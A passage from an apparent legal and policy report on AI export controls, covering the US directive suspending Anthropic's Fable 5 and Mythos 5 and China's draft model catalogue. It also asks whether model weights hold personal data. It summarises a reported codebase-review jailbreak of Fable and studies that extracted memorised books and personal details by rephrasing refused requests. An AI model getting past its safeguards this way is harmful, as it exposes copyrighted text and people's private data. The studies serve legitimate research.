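The rule stayed in the regulations, although the Trump administration is often said to have repealed it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. Commerce told GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO accepted this but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the decision.

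BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS then planned a formal rescission by the end of September 2026. On 7 August the online Code of Federal Regulations still contained the exception for model weights, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

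BIS did not replace the controls on weights. Its May 2025 measures concerned chips. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American law, and promised guidance on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that these steps did not address the rule's provisions on weights. American companies could again send the weights of their best models to most of the world without a licence, and until June 2026 only their own interest in keeping the files secret stopped them.

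### The Fable and Mythos directive

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which was essentially its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks. Days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

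Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide and two models that no export control had previously restricted.

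Anthropic could not carry out the order as written because it did not know its users' nationalities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers register with an email address and are not asked for their citizenship. An IP address gives a rough location, which a user can easily disguise, and does not distinguish an American in Paris from a French citizen there. An American customer could also pass the model's answers on to a foreigner. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

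Commerce got two models withdrawn worldwide within hours, much faster than anything in European data law. Ireland's regulator took 34 months to order Meta to stop its transfers, and that order never took effect. Commerce had to deal with only Anthropic, an American company that ran the models itself. If Anthropic had given customers the weights, they could have kept using their copies.

The government gave its reasons mostly through intermediaries. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the national security concern. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help someone get a cyber weapon working. The administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls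 only after the company refused.

The partner was Amazon, as Anthropic later indicated by attributing the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

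Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a jailbreak eventually. It argued that no developer can yet prevent them all, so applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Commerce published neither the Amazon report nor a technical assessment of its own, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Singling out one company also raised doubts about the motive, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was fighting the label in court.

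On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News (2026). MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic would restore access to Fable 5 gradually and that Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organisations, a narrower group than Lutnick's letter allowed. The government also set up a voluntary scheme to review models before release.

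### Is hosted access an export?

The directive raised a legal question that the 2025 rule had avoided. It is unclear whether Anthropic sends a model abroad, or releases its technology to a foreigner, when the foreigner asks the model a question and gets an answer.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

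Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive them, but it would have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that these employees may include the researchers best placed to fix a jailbreak. BIS exempted such employees in 2025, but Commerce included them in 2026.

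Using the model is the hardest activity to call an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies on what BIS wrote when it revised its definitions in 2016. BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and a hosted model works in much the same way. If using Fable is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

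Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access to the model looks more like giving them the technology.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of software. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like source code, the version that people write and read. BIS nevertheless excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that hosted access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

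This is a good argument about the text of the regulations but a weaker one about the danger, because a company can gain from distilling a model without recovering its weights. BIS recognised this in the 2025 rule, which made developers count the computation behind a closed model that supplied much of their training data.

The government could also argue that particular answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some hacking tools. If Fable explained to a foreigner how to build one, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But the argument would justify blocking those answers, and it would support banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably. The directive also does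 not fit this argument, because it named the two models as the controlled items and did not say which answers or hacking tools Commerce was worried about.

The legal provisions Commerce cited did not fit the order well either. One concerns military and intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

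Entry 4E091 would not have helped. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that Commerce could have used it, since BIS had rescinded the rule. The entry was still formally in the regulations, but it covered only weights, and BIS had said when issuing the rule that it was not restricting hosted access.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in an exemption for software that a company has already distributed widely. But the essay's reasoning makes this defence hard to use, because if customers who query Fable never receive the model, Anthropic has not distributed it to them. The company could argue that hosted access is not an export or that Fable is already public, but each argument weakens the other.

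On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington, D.C., arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not a release. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. If the bill becomes law, BIS could treat a query from abroad much as European regulators treat a technician in another country who opens a customer's record. Commerce would still have to control the model itself first, through an entry like 4E091 or another letter to a single company, and Anthropic would still not know which of its users were foreign.

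## China's draft export controls on large models

The Anthropic directive left open whether a foreigner who queries a hosted model has received an export. Four months later, on 16 October 2026, China's government proposed draft rules under which such queries would not count as exports, but a foreign company would receive an export if it installed one of China's most advanced unpublished models on its own servers.

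The draft, *Announcement No. 48* of the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to a long-standing Chinese catalogue. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that companies may not export at all. The second, which is much longer, lists "restricted" technologies that companies may export with a licence.

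Twenty-three of the 40 additions concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (software that lets a model plan and carry out tasks), computing clusters and information processing.

### A draft with one part already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited public comments on the draft until 15 November. The additions have no legal effect until the two ministries adopt a final catalogue, which they had not done by 28 October, according to Token Runner's item-by-item explanation of the draft, *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

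The announcement also created a temporary duty that began the same day. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register on the ministry's online system before it exports any technology in the draft, even if it started the deal earlier. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it owns such technology;
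- does anything else for which the ministry specifically requires registration.

The company has to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal, but it does not have to wait for a licence.

In a question-and-answer text carried by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, the ministry's spokesperson explained that companies must judge for themselves whether the duty covers their technology. European exporters also assess their own transfers, but they keep the results on file until a regulator asks for them, whereas the Chinese ministry gets the information before the export. The spokesperson said one purpose of the duty is to show officials how much demand there is for exporting these technologies.

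### Three tests for a restricted model

A large model would become a restricted technology if it met any one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same threshold as in the American rule of 2025.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities are at a "globally leading level". Token Runner reports that a note in the draft defines this as a top-ten place in mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

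An inspector can check the second test most easily by counting the numbers in the file. The first depends on the developer's training records.

The third test is the least predictable. Different evaluations rank models differently, and a new model has no public ranking until someone outside the company tests it. A company that publishes a model's weights on launch day could perhaps argue that the model was not yet in anyone's top ten. Rankings also change, so a model ranked ninth in October may be fifteenth by January. If it is small enough to pass the other two tests, its developer could then export it freely.

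The ministry did not say which existing models meet the tests. Rong (荣, 2026) tried to identify them in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews. Three models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion and Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it in the world's top ten, so it meets the third test.

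Most of these models would still be exempt, because the announcement excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change them. Rong treats the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max the same way. ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because Baidu has not published it.

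Rong's classification applies to the files that anyone can already download. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro further for a foreign bank and kept the result private, the new version would presumably have to go through the tests separately.

### Using a model and holding it

The spokesperson said the main question is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. ERNIE 5.0 is an example of how this would work if the ministries adopt the draft unchanged and Rong has classified the model correctly.

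| What Baidu might do with ERNIE 5.0 | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answer foreign users through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| Sell foreign customers online software that uses the model | Not controlled |
| Put a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not controlled |
| Run the model in Baidu's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
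| Install the model on a foreign bank's servers | Controlled, licence needed |
| Publish the weights | Controlled, but an automatic licence is available |

In the first two cases, the weights stay with Baidu. In the fourth, they leave China but Baidu still controls the servers, which the ministry regards as relatively low-risk. The bank would have a copy that Baidu could not take back by switching off a service.

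The third case does not fit this pattern, because a model that runs on a phone has to be stored on the phone. A lightweight version is smaller and usually weaker, which may be why the ministry tolerates it. The spokesperson did not say how small the version has to be.

A rule that separates using a model from holding its weights is much easier to apply than the order Anthropic received in June. Under the draft, Baidu would not need to know its users' nationalities, because a query is not an export whoever sends it. The 2025 American rule also did not restrict hosted access. The disadvantage of both rules is that a foreign competitor can still collect a model's answers and train its own model on them.

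European data law and China's own data rules both treat viewing a record from abroad as a transfer. Under its draft controls, China would define export more narrowly for models than for databases.

### A model's first release

The exclusion for public technology covers only what is already public, so an unreleased model does not qualify. Once a company posts the model's weights, people in almost any country can download them, so the first release is an export.

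Two earlier authorities avoided this conclusion. In *Lindqvist*, the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat putting a page on the web as a transfer to every country with an internet connection. In 2025, the US export control office exempted open weights altogether. China's draft would count publication as an export but make permission easy to get. According to the spokesperson, companies that open-source AI technology can use automatic licences and similar measures, and can basically export as soon as they file.

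It is unclear how automatic these licences would be, because the spokesperson did not say whether the ministry could delay or refuse a particular release. Even if it never did either, it would learn of each major release before foreign users had the file, and it could tighten the procedure later. The government can only control open weights before their release, because it cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

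The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have gone through the temporary registration. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that both had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The next day, according to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

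*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models before the registration. The registration therefore did not open foreign markets to the company, but it showed that the procedure can be quick, since both companies finished within a week of the announcement. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) quotes the CCTV-linked account's assurance that AI companies can continue to commercialise their products "as usual". The account had an interest in calming the industry, and these were easy cases. A company that wants to install a closed model on a foreign customer's servers will need an ordinary licence once the rules take effect, and nobody has yet had to apply for one.

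### Models trained on protected data

Two further entries depend on a model's training data. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. It would restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from the data laws that already require some companies to store such data in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

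These entries apply regardless of model size, as Yuyuan Tantian points out. If an electricity company trained a model of a few billion parameters on important data about the power grid, it would need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if the model fell far below the other thresholds. The weights would have the same status as the data, whether or not anyone could extract the data from them.

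The draft may leave companies unsure which data counts as important, as earlier rules did. Under the internet regulator's 2024 rule, data is not important unless the authorities have said so. Companies would find the controls on models much easier to follow if that rule also covered training data. The spokesperson did not address whether it does.

The spokesperson's assurance about hosted access also did not clearly extend to core data. It covered companies that use "restricted" models to serve foreign customers, but a model trained on core data would be prohibited rather than restricted. A cautious company would probably not let foreigners query such a model.

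### Manus: moving the company

A company can also take its technology abroad by relocating. Manus became well known in the spring of 2025 for an AI agent it had developed in China. According to Rong, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent technology into its own products.

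Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

Rong describes the Singapore company as a shell meant to package Chinese technology and sell it to an American giant. A Fudan University institute called this "bathing-style" expansion abroad, presumably because the company washes off its Chinese origins.

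A control that applies only when a file crosses the border would be easy to evade in this way, because by the time of the sale the seller is a foreign company with its engineers abroad. Beijing reached Manus through its investment rules instead, and has since added to them with State Council regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Rong, these regulations control what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue defines which technologies matter. The temporary registration duty also covers a change to foreign ownership or control, so a company in Manus's position that still held listed technology in China would now have to tell the ministry before the sale.

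Beijing won a reversal, but it took about eight months from Meta's announcement. Returning the shares would not have erased anything Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime.

The new catalogue might not catch the next Manus, because its entry on agents has demanding thresholds. An agent technology would be restricted if it met one of three sets of conditions:

- It can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the job and 90% success on the steps.
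- It can run at least 60 agents at once, finish within twice the time a single agent takes, and keep the agents at least 85% consistent.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

Separate conditions cover agents that make fast decisions in complex, changing situations, as in strategy games. The draft would ban exports of agent technology that performs at a high level and mainly serves defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A young company whose agent fell short of every threshold could still move abroad without triggering the catalogue's controls, and Beijing would again have to rely on its investment rules.

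### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry gives safety as its main reason for the revision. One of the prohibited AI technologies generates malicious code and alters it automatically. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use it against critical information infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that it could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson also called the revision routine, and said it follows international practice and is not aimed at any country.

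Outsiders have put more weight on competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as the latest step to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its rivalry with Washington. Chinese commentators do not really deny this. Analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China used to depend on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it needs to stop core technologies from flowing out. As early as July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers overseas.

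Safety concerns explain the entry on malicious code well, but not the treatment of large models. A company seeking to publish a powerful model for the whole world would get an automatic licence, while one seeking to install the same model for a single foreign bank would need an ordinary licence. If officials were mainly worried about misuse, they would treat publication as more dangerous. The rules make more sense as a way to keep closed technology out of foreign hands while spreading Chinese open-weight models as widely as possible.

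Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness helps safety because testing a model costs far less than training one, so once the weights are public, researchers and governments everywhere can look for dangers and build defences. This is true, but attackers can download the same weights.

The top-ten test could also serve either purpose. It protects China's lead, since a model is no longer controlled once enough competitors have overtaken it, even though its abilities have not changed. But there is also a safety case for dropping such models, because controlling a model achieves little if anyone planning harm can easily get a better one. A similar argument supported the American rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one.

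Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's technical thresholds, which apply to every destination, with the American practice of sorting countries by how much Washington trusts them. But the spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China too would favor some countries.

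## Training data, and weights that contain it

China's draft rules would control some models because of the data their developers trained them on. Such controls are useful only for data that a government can still keep at home, and much of the data used to train a large model is already abroad.

### Which data a government can hold back

Most of the text in a large model's main training run comes from the web. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and Hugging Face offers FineWeb, a cleaned selection of about 15 trillion tokens. Developers in any country with open internet access can download both.

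The size of the training data does little to prevent someone from copying it out. The illustrative model with 2 trillion parameters was trained on 8 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 32 terabytes, sixteen times the size of the model's weights, but a 10-gigabit line would carry it in about seven hours.

Other data exists in only a few places. Hospitals hold patient records, banks hold payment histories, carmakers hold recordings from their cars, and AI companies hold their users' conversations. Developers also pay doctors, programmers and mathematicians to write difficult problems with worked solutions. The owners can withhold any of this data, so a government can order them to.

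Western governments have so far chosen which data to protect based on privacy and espionage concerns, not its value for training AI models. A few thousand expert-written programming problems may improve a model more than a million medical bills would, but the main American and European data transfer rules do not cover the problems because they contain no information about identifiable people.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

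The US Department of Justice issued its rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), on 8 January 2025, under the same emergency powers that presidents use for sanctions. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. In *Data Security*, the department calls the restrictions "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the ways foreign governments could use the data.

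The rule names six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It restricts dealings with their governments and with "covered persons", who include:

- companies based in one of those countries or organised under its laws;
- foreign companies at least half owned by such countries, companies or people;
- foreigners who mainly live in one of those countries;
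- foreigners who work for one of those governments or companies, wherever they live.

The department can also add people and firms by name. Citizenship alone does not make someone covered. A Chinese citizen living in Texas is treated as an American for this purpose, and one living in Paris is not covered unless she works for a covered company. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, depends on citizenship.

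The restrictions apply once a company gives the same recipient enough data within twelve months. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers to companies' questions, gives these thresholds:

| Type of data | Bulk starts at |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
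| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a data set mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed military and government sites, or for data that a seller markets as being about soldiers or officials.

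Above these thresholds, an American company may not sell the data to a covered person or license access to it. It also may not give a covered person bulk genomic data under a supplier, employment or investment contract. It may share other kinds of data under such contracts if it follows security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency. If the buyer is in a third country, such as a German firm, the seller must make it promise not to pass the data on to a country of concern, and must report any suspected breach of that promise to the government within 14 days. European standard clauses also restrict onward transfers, but do not require the exporter to report each suspected breach to a government.

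The American rule is stricter than the GDPR in two respects. A person's consent does not make a sale of their data legal, and the rule still covers anonymised or encrypted data, because a foreign government with enough other information may be able to identify the people in it.

The Justice Department's rule does not cover most scraped text. Its definition of sensitive data excludes material lawfully available to the public through widely distributed media, and expressive works such as books and films are exempt. But the rule can still cover data that a company derives from public material. In one of the department's examples, a company scrapes public photos from social media and uses them to build a database of face scans for training recognition software. Hiring a project manager who lives in a country of concern to run that database is a restricted transaction.

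### Two examples about AI models

The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, contains two examples in which the data is inside a model. In one, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. The chatbot can repeat some of that data in its answers, though that is not its purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The parent's subscription counts as an illegal sale of the data because the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that a subscriber could get the data out of the chatbot. The department accepts that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give anyone access to the data it was trained on.

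In the second example, an online gambling company has an algorithm that picks out impulsive users for advertising. The company trained the algorithm on bulk personal identifiers, and the algorithm may reveal them. A subsidiary of a foreign company licenses the algorithm and passes it to its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers. The department treats this as evasion.

In the chatbot example, hosted access alone is enough to violate the rule, which therefore goes further than the 2025 rule on weights. The department looks at what data the recipient could extract, whatever form the product takes, so selling the chatbot's weights to a Chinese company would presumably be illegal too. The rule would probably not apply to a model that could not reproduce anyone's records. The department told companies that the rule does not cover inferences alone, such as concluding from hotel bills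 that someone travels for business, and the patterns a model learns look more like inferences than records.

A company may also be able to avoid the ban on selling data by giving its model away. The ban covers sales, licences and "similar commercial transactions". Under the definitions reproduced on CustomsMobile, an American researcher does not break the ban by swapping genomic data with a co-author in a country of concern if neither side pays. A company that let anyone download the weights of a medical model that leaks its training data could argue that it had sold nothing. The department might answer that a free licence is still a licence, and nobody has tested the point.

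The rule seems largely untested. The department held back civil enforcement against companies acting in good faith until 8 July 2025, and *DOJ Poised To Pounce On Data Security Violators* (Bantz, 2025) reported that lawyers expected investigations soon afterwards. In autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Data Transfer Rule Gives In-House Counsel Few Guideposts* noted that the programme had no test cases yet. In May 2026 the department's page on the programme still listed no enforcement action. According to WilmerHale's *October 6 Data Security Program Deadline Looms*, a civil penalty can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violations can lead to prosecution.

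The Federal Trade Commission has done slightly more under a related 2024 law, which bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to four of the same countries. On 9 February 2026 it wrote to 13 companies to remind them of the law, after finding that they offered information on whether people had served in the armed forces. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) also describes a private lawsuit over web browsing data. Private parties cannot sue under the Justice Department's rule, so the plaintiffs allege a violation of it to support a claim under wiretap law.

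### DeepSeek and its European users

European data protection law applies to AI companies that serve users in Europe. Anything a person in Germany types into a chatbot or uploads to it can be personal data and can also become training data. An American company that has joined the Data Privacy Framework can transfer these conversations to the United States and train on them there if it has a legal basis for the training. DeepSeek could not transfer conversations to China under a similar approval, because the European Commission has not issued an adequacy decision for China.

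Italy's regulator acted first, ordering DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop handling Italians' data after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be as safe in China as in the EU. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) wrote to the company on 6 May, asking it to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did not comply. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no office in Europe, and on 27 June the commissioner turned to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which anyone can report illegal content to a platform. She sent notices to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the app. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*, she had coordinated this with other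 German regulators.

A German who types into DeepSeek's app looks much like Maria booking her New York hotel on the hotel's own website, which the EDPB does not count as a transfer. But *Google and Apple informed that the smart application DeepSeek does not meet*, on the Icelandic government's portal Ísland.is, describes the data as passing to processors in China. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR because it offers its service in Europe, so it can be the exporter when it passes the data to a separate firm. A company that did all its processing itself might escape the transfer rules, though not the rest of the GDPR.

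Apple and Google had to review the notices but did not have to agree with them, and neither seems to have removed the app in Germany. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method makes app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one member state and acceptable in the next. Both objections are fair, but the commissioner had few other ways to put pressure on DeepSeek.

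Even complete success against DeepSeek's app would have left the model's weights available in Europe. A German company can download them and run the model on a server in Frankfurt without sending anything to China, which is good for data protection because users' data stays local. Export controls on weights would have the opposite effect, restricting the weights but allowing the app.

### Beijing's talks on training data

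China's government has considered protecting training data for its value to AI. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One person familiar with the talks said officials had also raised the idea of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

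Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had discussed restricting the transfer abroad of important data used to train models and limiting foreigners' ability to download weights, according to Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026). Reuters could not confirm the report at the time.

The October draft catalogue was less strict about downloads. Without its proposed controls on models trained on protected data, a company could train on such data at home and export the resulting model.

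### Are weights personal data?

European law may already make the link between data and model that China's draft would create with a new rule. If a model's weights contain personal data, then sending them from Paris to a company outside the European Economic Area is a transfer, and Chapter V of the GDPR applies without any new law.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued against this in a discussion paper of July 2024, reasoning that a language model does not store sentences. The developer splits the training text into tokens, so a surname may end up in two or three pieces, and training turns the relations between tokens into numbers. No single number refers to a person the way an IP address or a vehicle identification number can. In the commissioner's view, if the model later produces a true statement about someone, that output is personal data, and the company running the model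 is responsible for it. The stored model file is not personal data, so nobody can demand that a developer delete their data from it, and illegal training does not by itself make it illegal to use the finished model. The commissioner acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but considered such attacks too laborious, and perhaps too unlawful, to count as a likely means of identifying people.

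The EDPB (2024) disagreed five months later in its Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's regulator had asked it when an AI model counts as anonymous, when developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train and use one, and what follows if they trained it unlawfully. The question of transfers abroad did not arise. The EDPB answered that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, and that regulators must judge each one separately. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to give out information about the people in its training data, or to imitate one person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

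According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, regulators should also apply an older European test for anonymous data, which depends on whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. The developer has to supply the evidence, including the results of its own attacks on the model.

So the two authorities differ mainly on a factual matter, how easily people can get training data out. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this in *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026). They gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked for the continuation. If a model refused, they tried many slightly garbled versions of the request until one got through. Then they kept asking for more, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly identical blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel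 the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Needed a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 began refusing requests early on, so its low figure may reflect refusals more than a lack of stored text. All four were hosted models with safeguards. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and calculate directly how likely the model is to produce a given passage. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this calculation in 2025 for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B and found that it had stored 42% of the same novel well enough to produce 50-token passages correctly at least half the time.

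A famous novel is an extreme case, because thousands of copies and quotations of it are online and models memorise repeated text best. The best-known evidence that models memorise ordinary people's details is older, from 2023, when Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of which matched web pages word for word. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI has since blocked the trick. The low cost counts against Hamburg's view that extraction takes disproportionate effort. But the researchers could not choose what the model released, so someone looking for one particular person's details would probably have found nothing.

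Copyright judges also disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data, though their rulings do not bind privacy regulators. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because its weights did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs, whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce.

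### The same file in different hands

The Court of Justice added a complication in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. After Spain's Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the board invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the people who wrote them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

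The judges held that data with the names removed is not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the board, which could match the codes to names. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The board still should have told people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and depended on whether the board could identify the writers.

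On this reasoning, the same weights could be personal data for an AI laboratory that knows how to extract memorised text, but not for a bakery that uses the model to answer emails. The court also repeated an earlier holding that information that identifies nobody can become personal data when its holder passes it to someone with the means to identify people. Sending weights from Europe to a skilled foreign laboratory would therefore be more likely to count as a transfer of personal data than sending them to a foreign bakery. Export control officials would also worry about the laboratory, though for other reasons. The court did not have to decide whose abilities count when data goes abroad, because Deloitte received the comments inside the EU.

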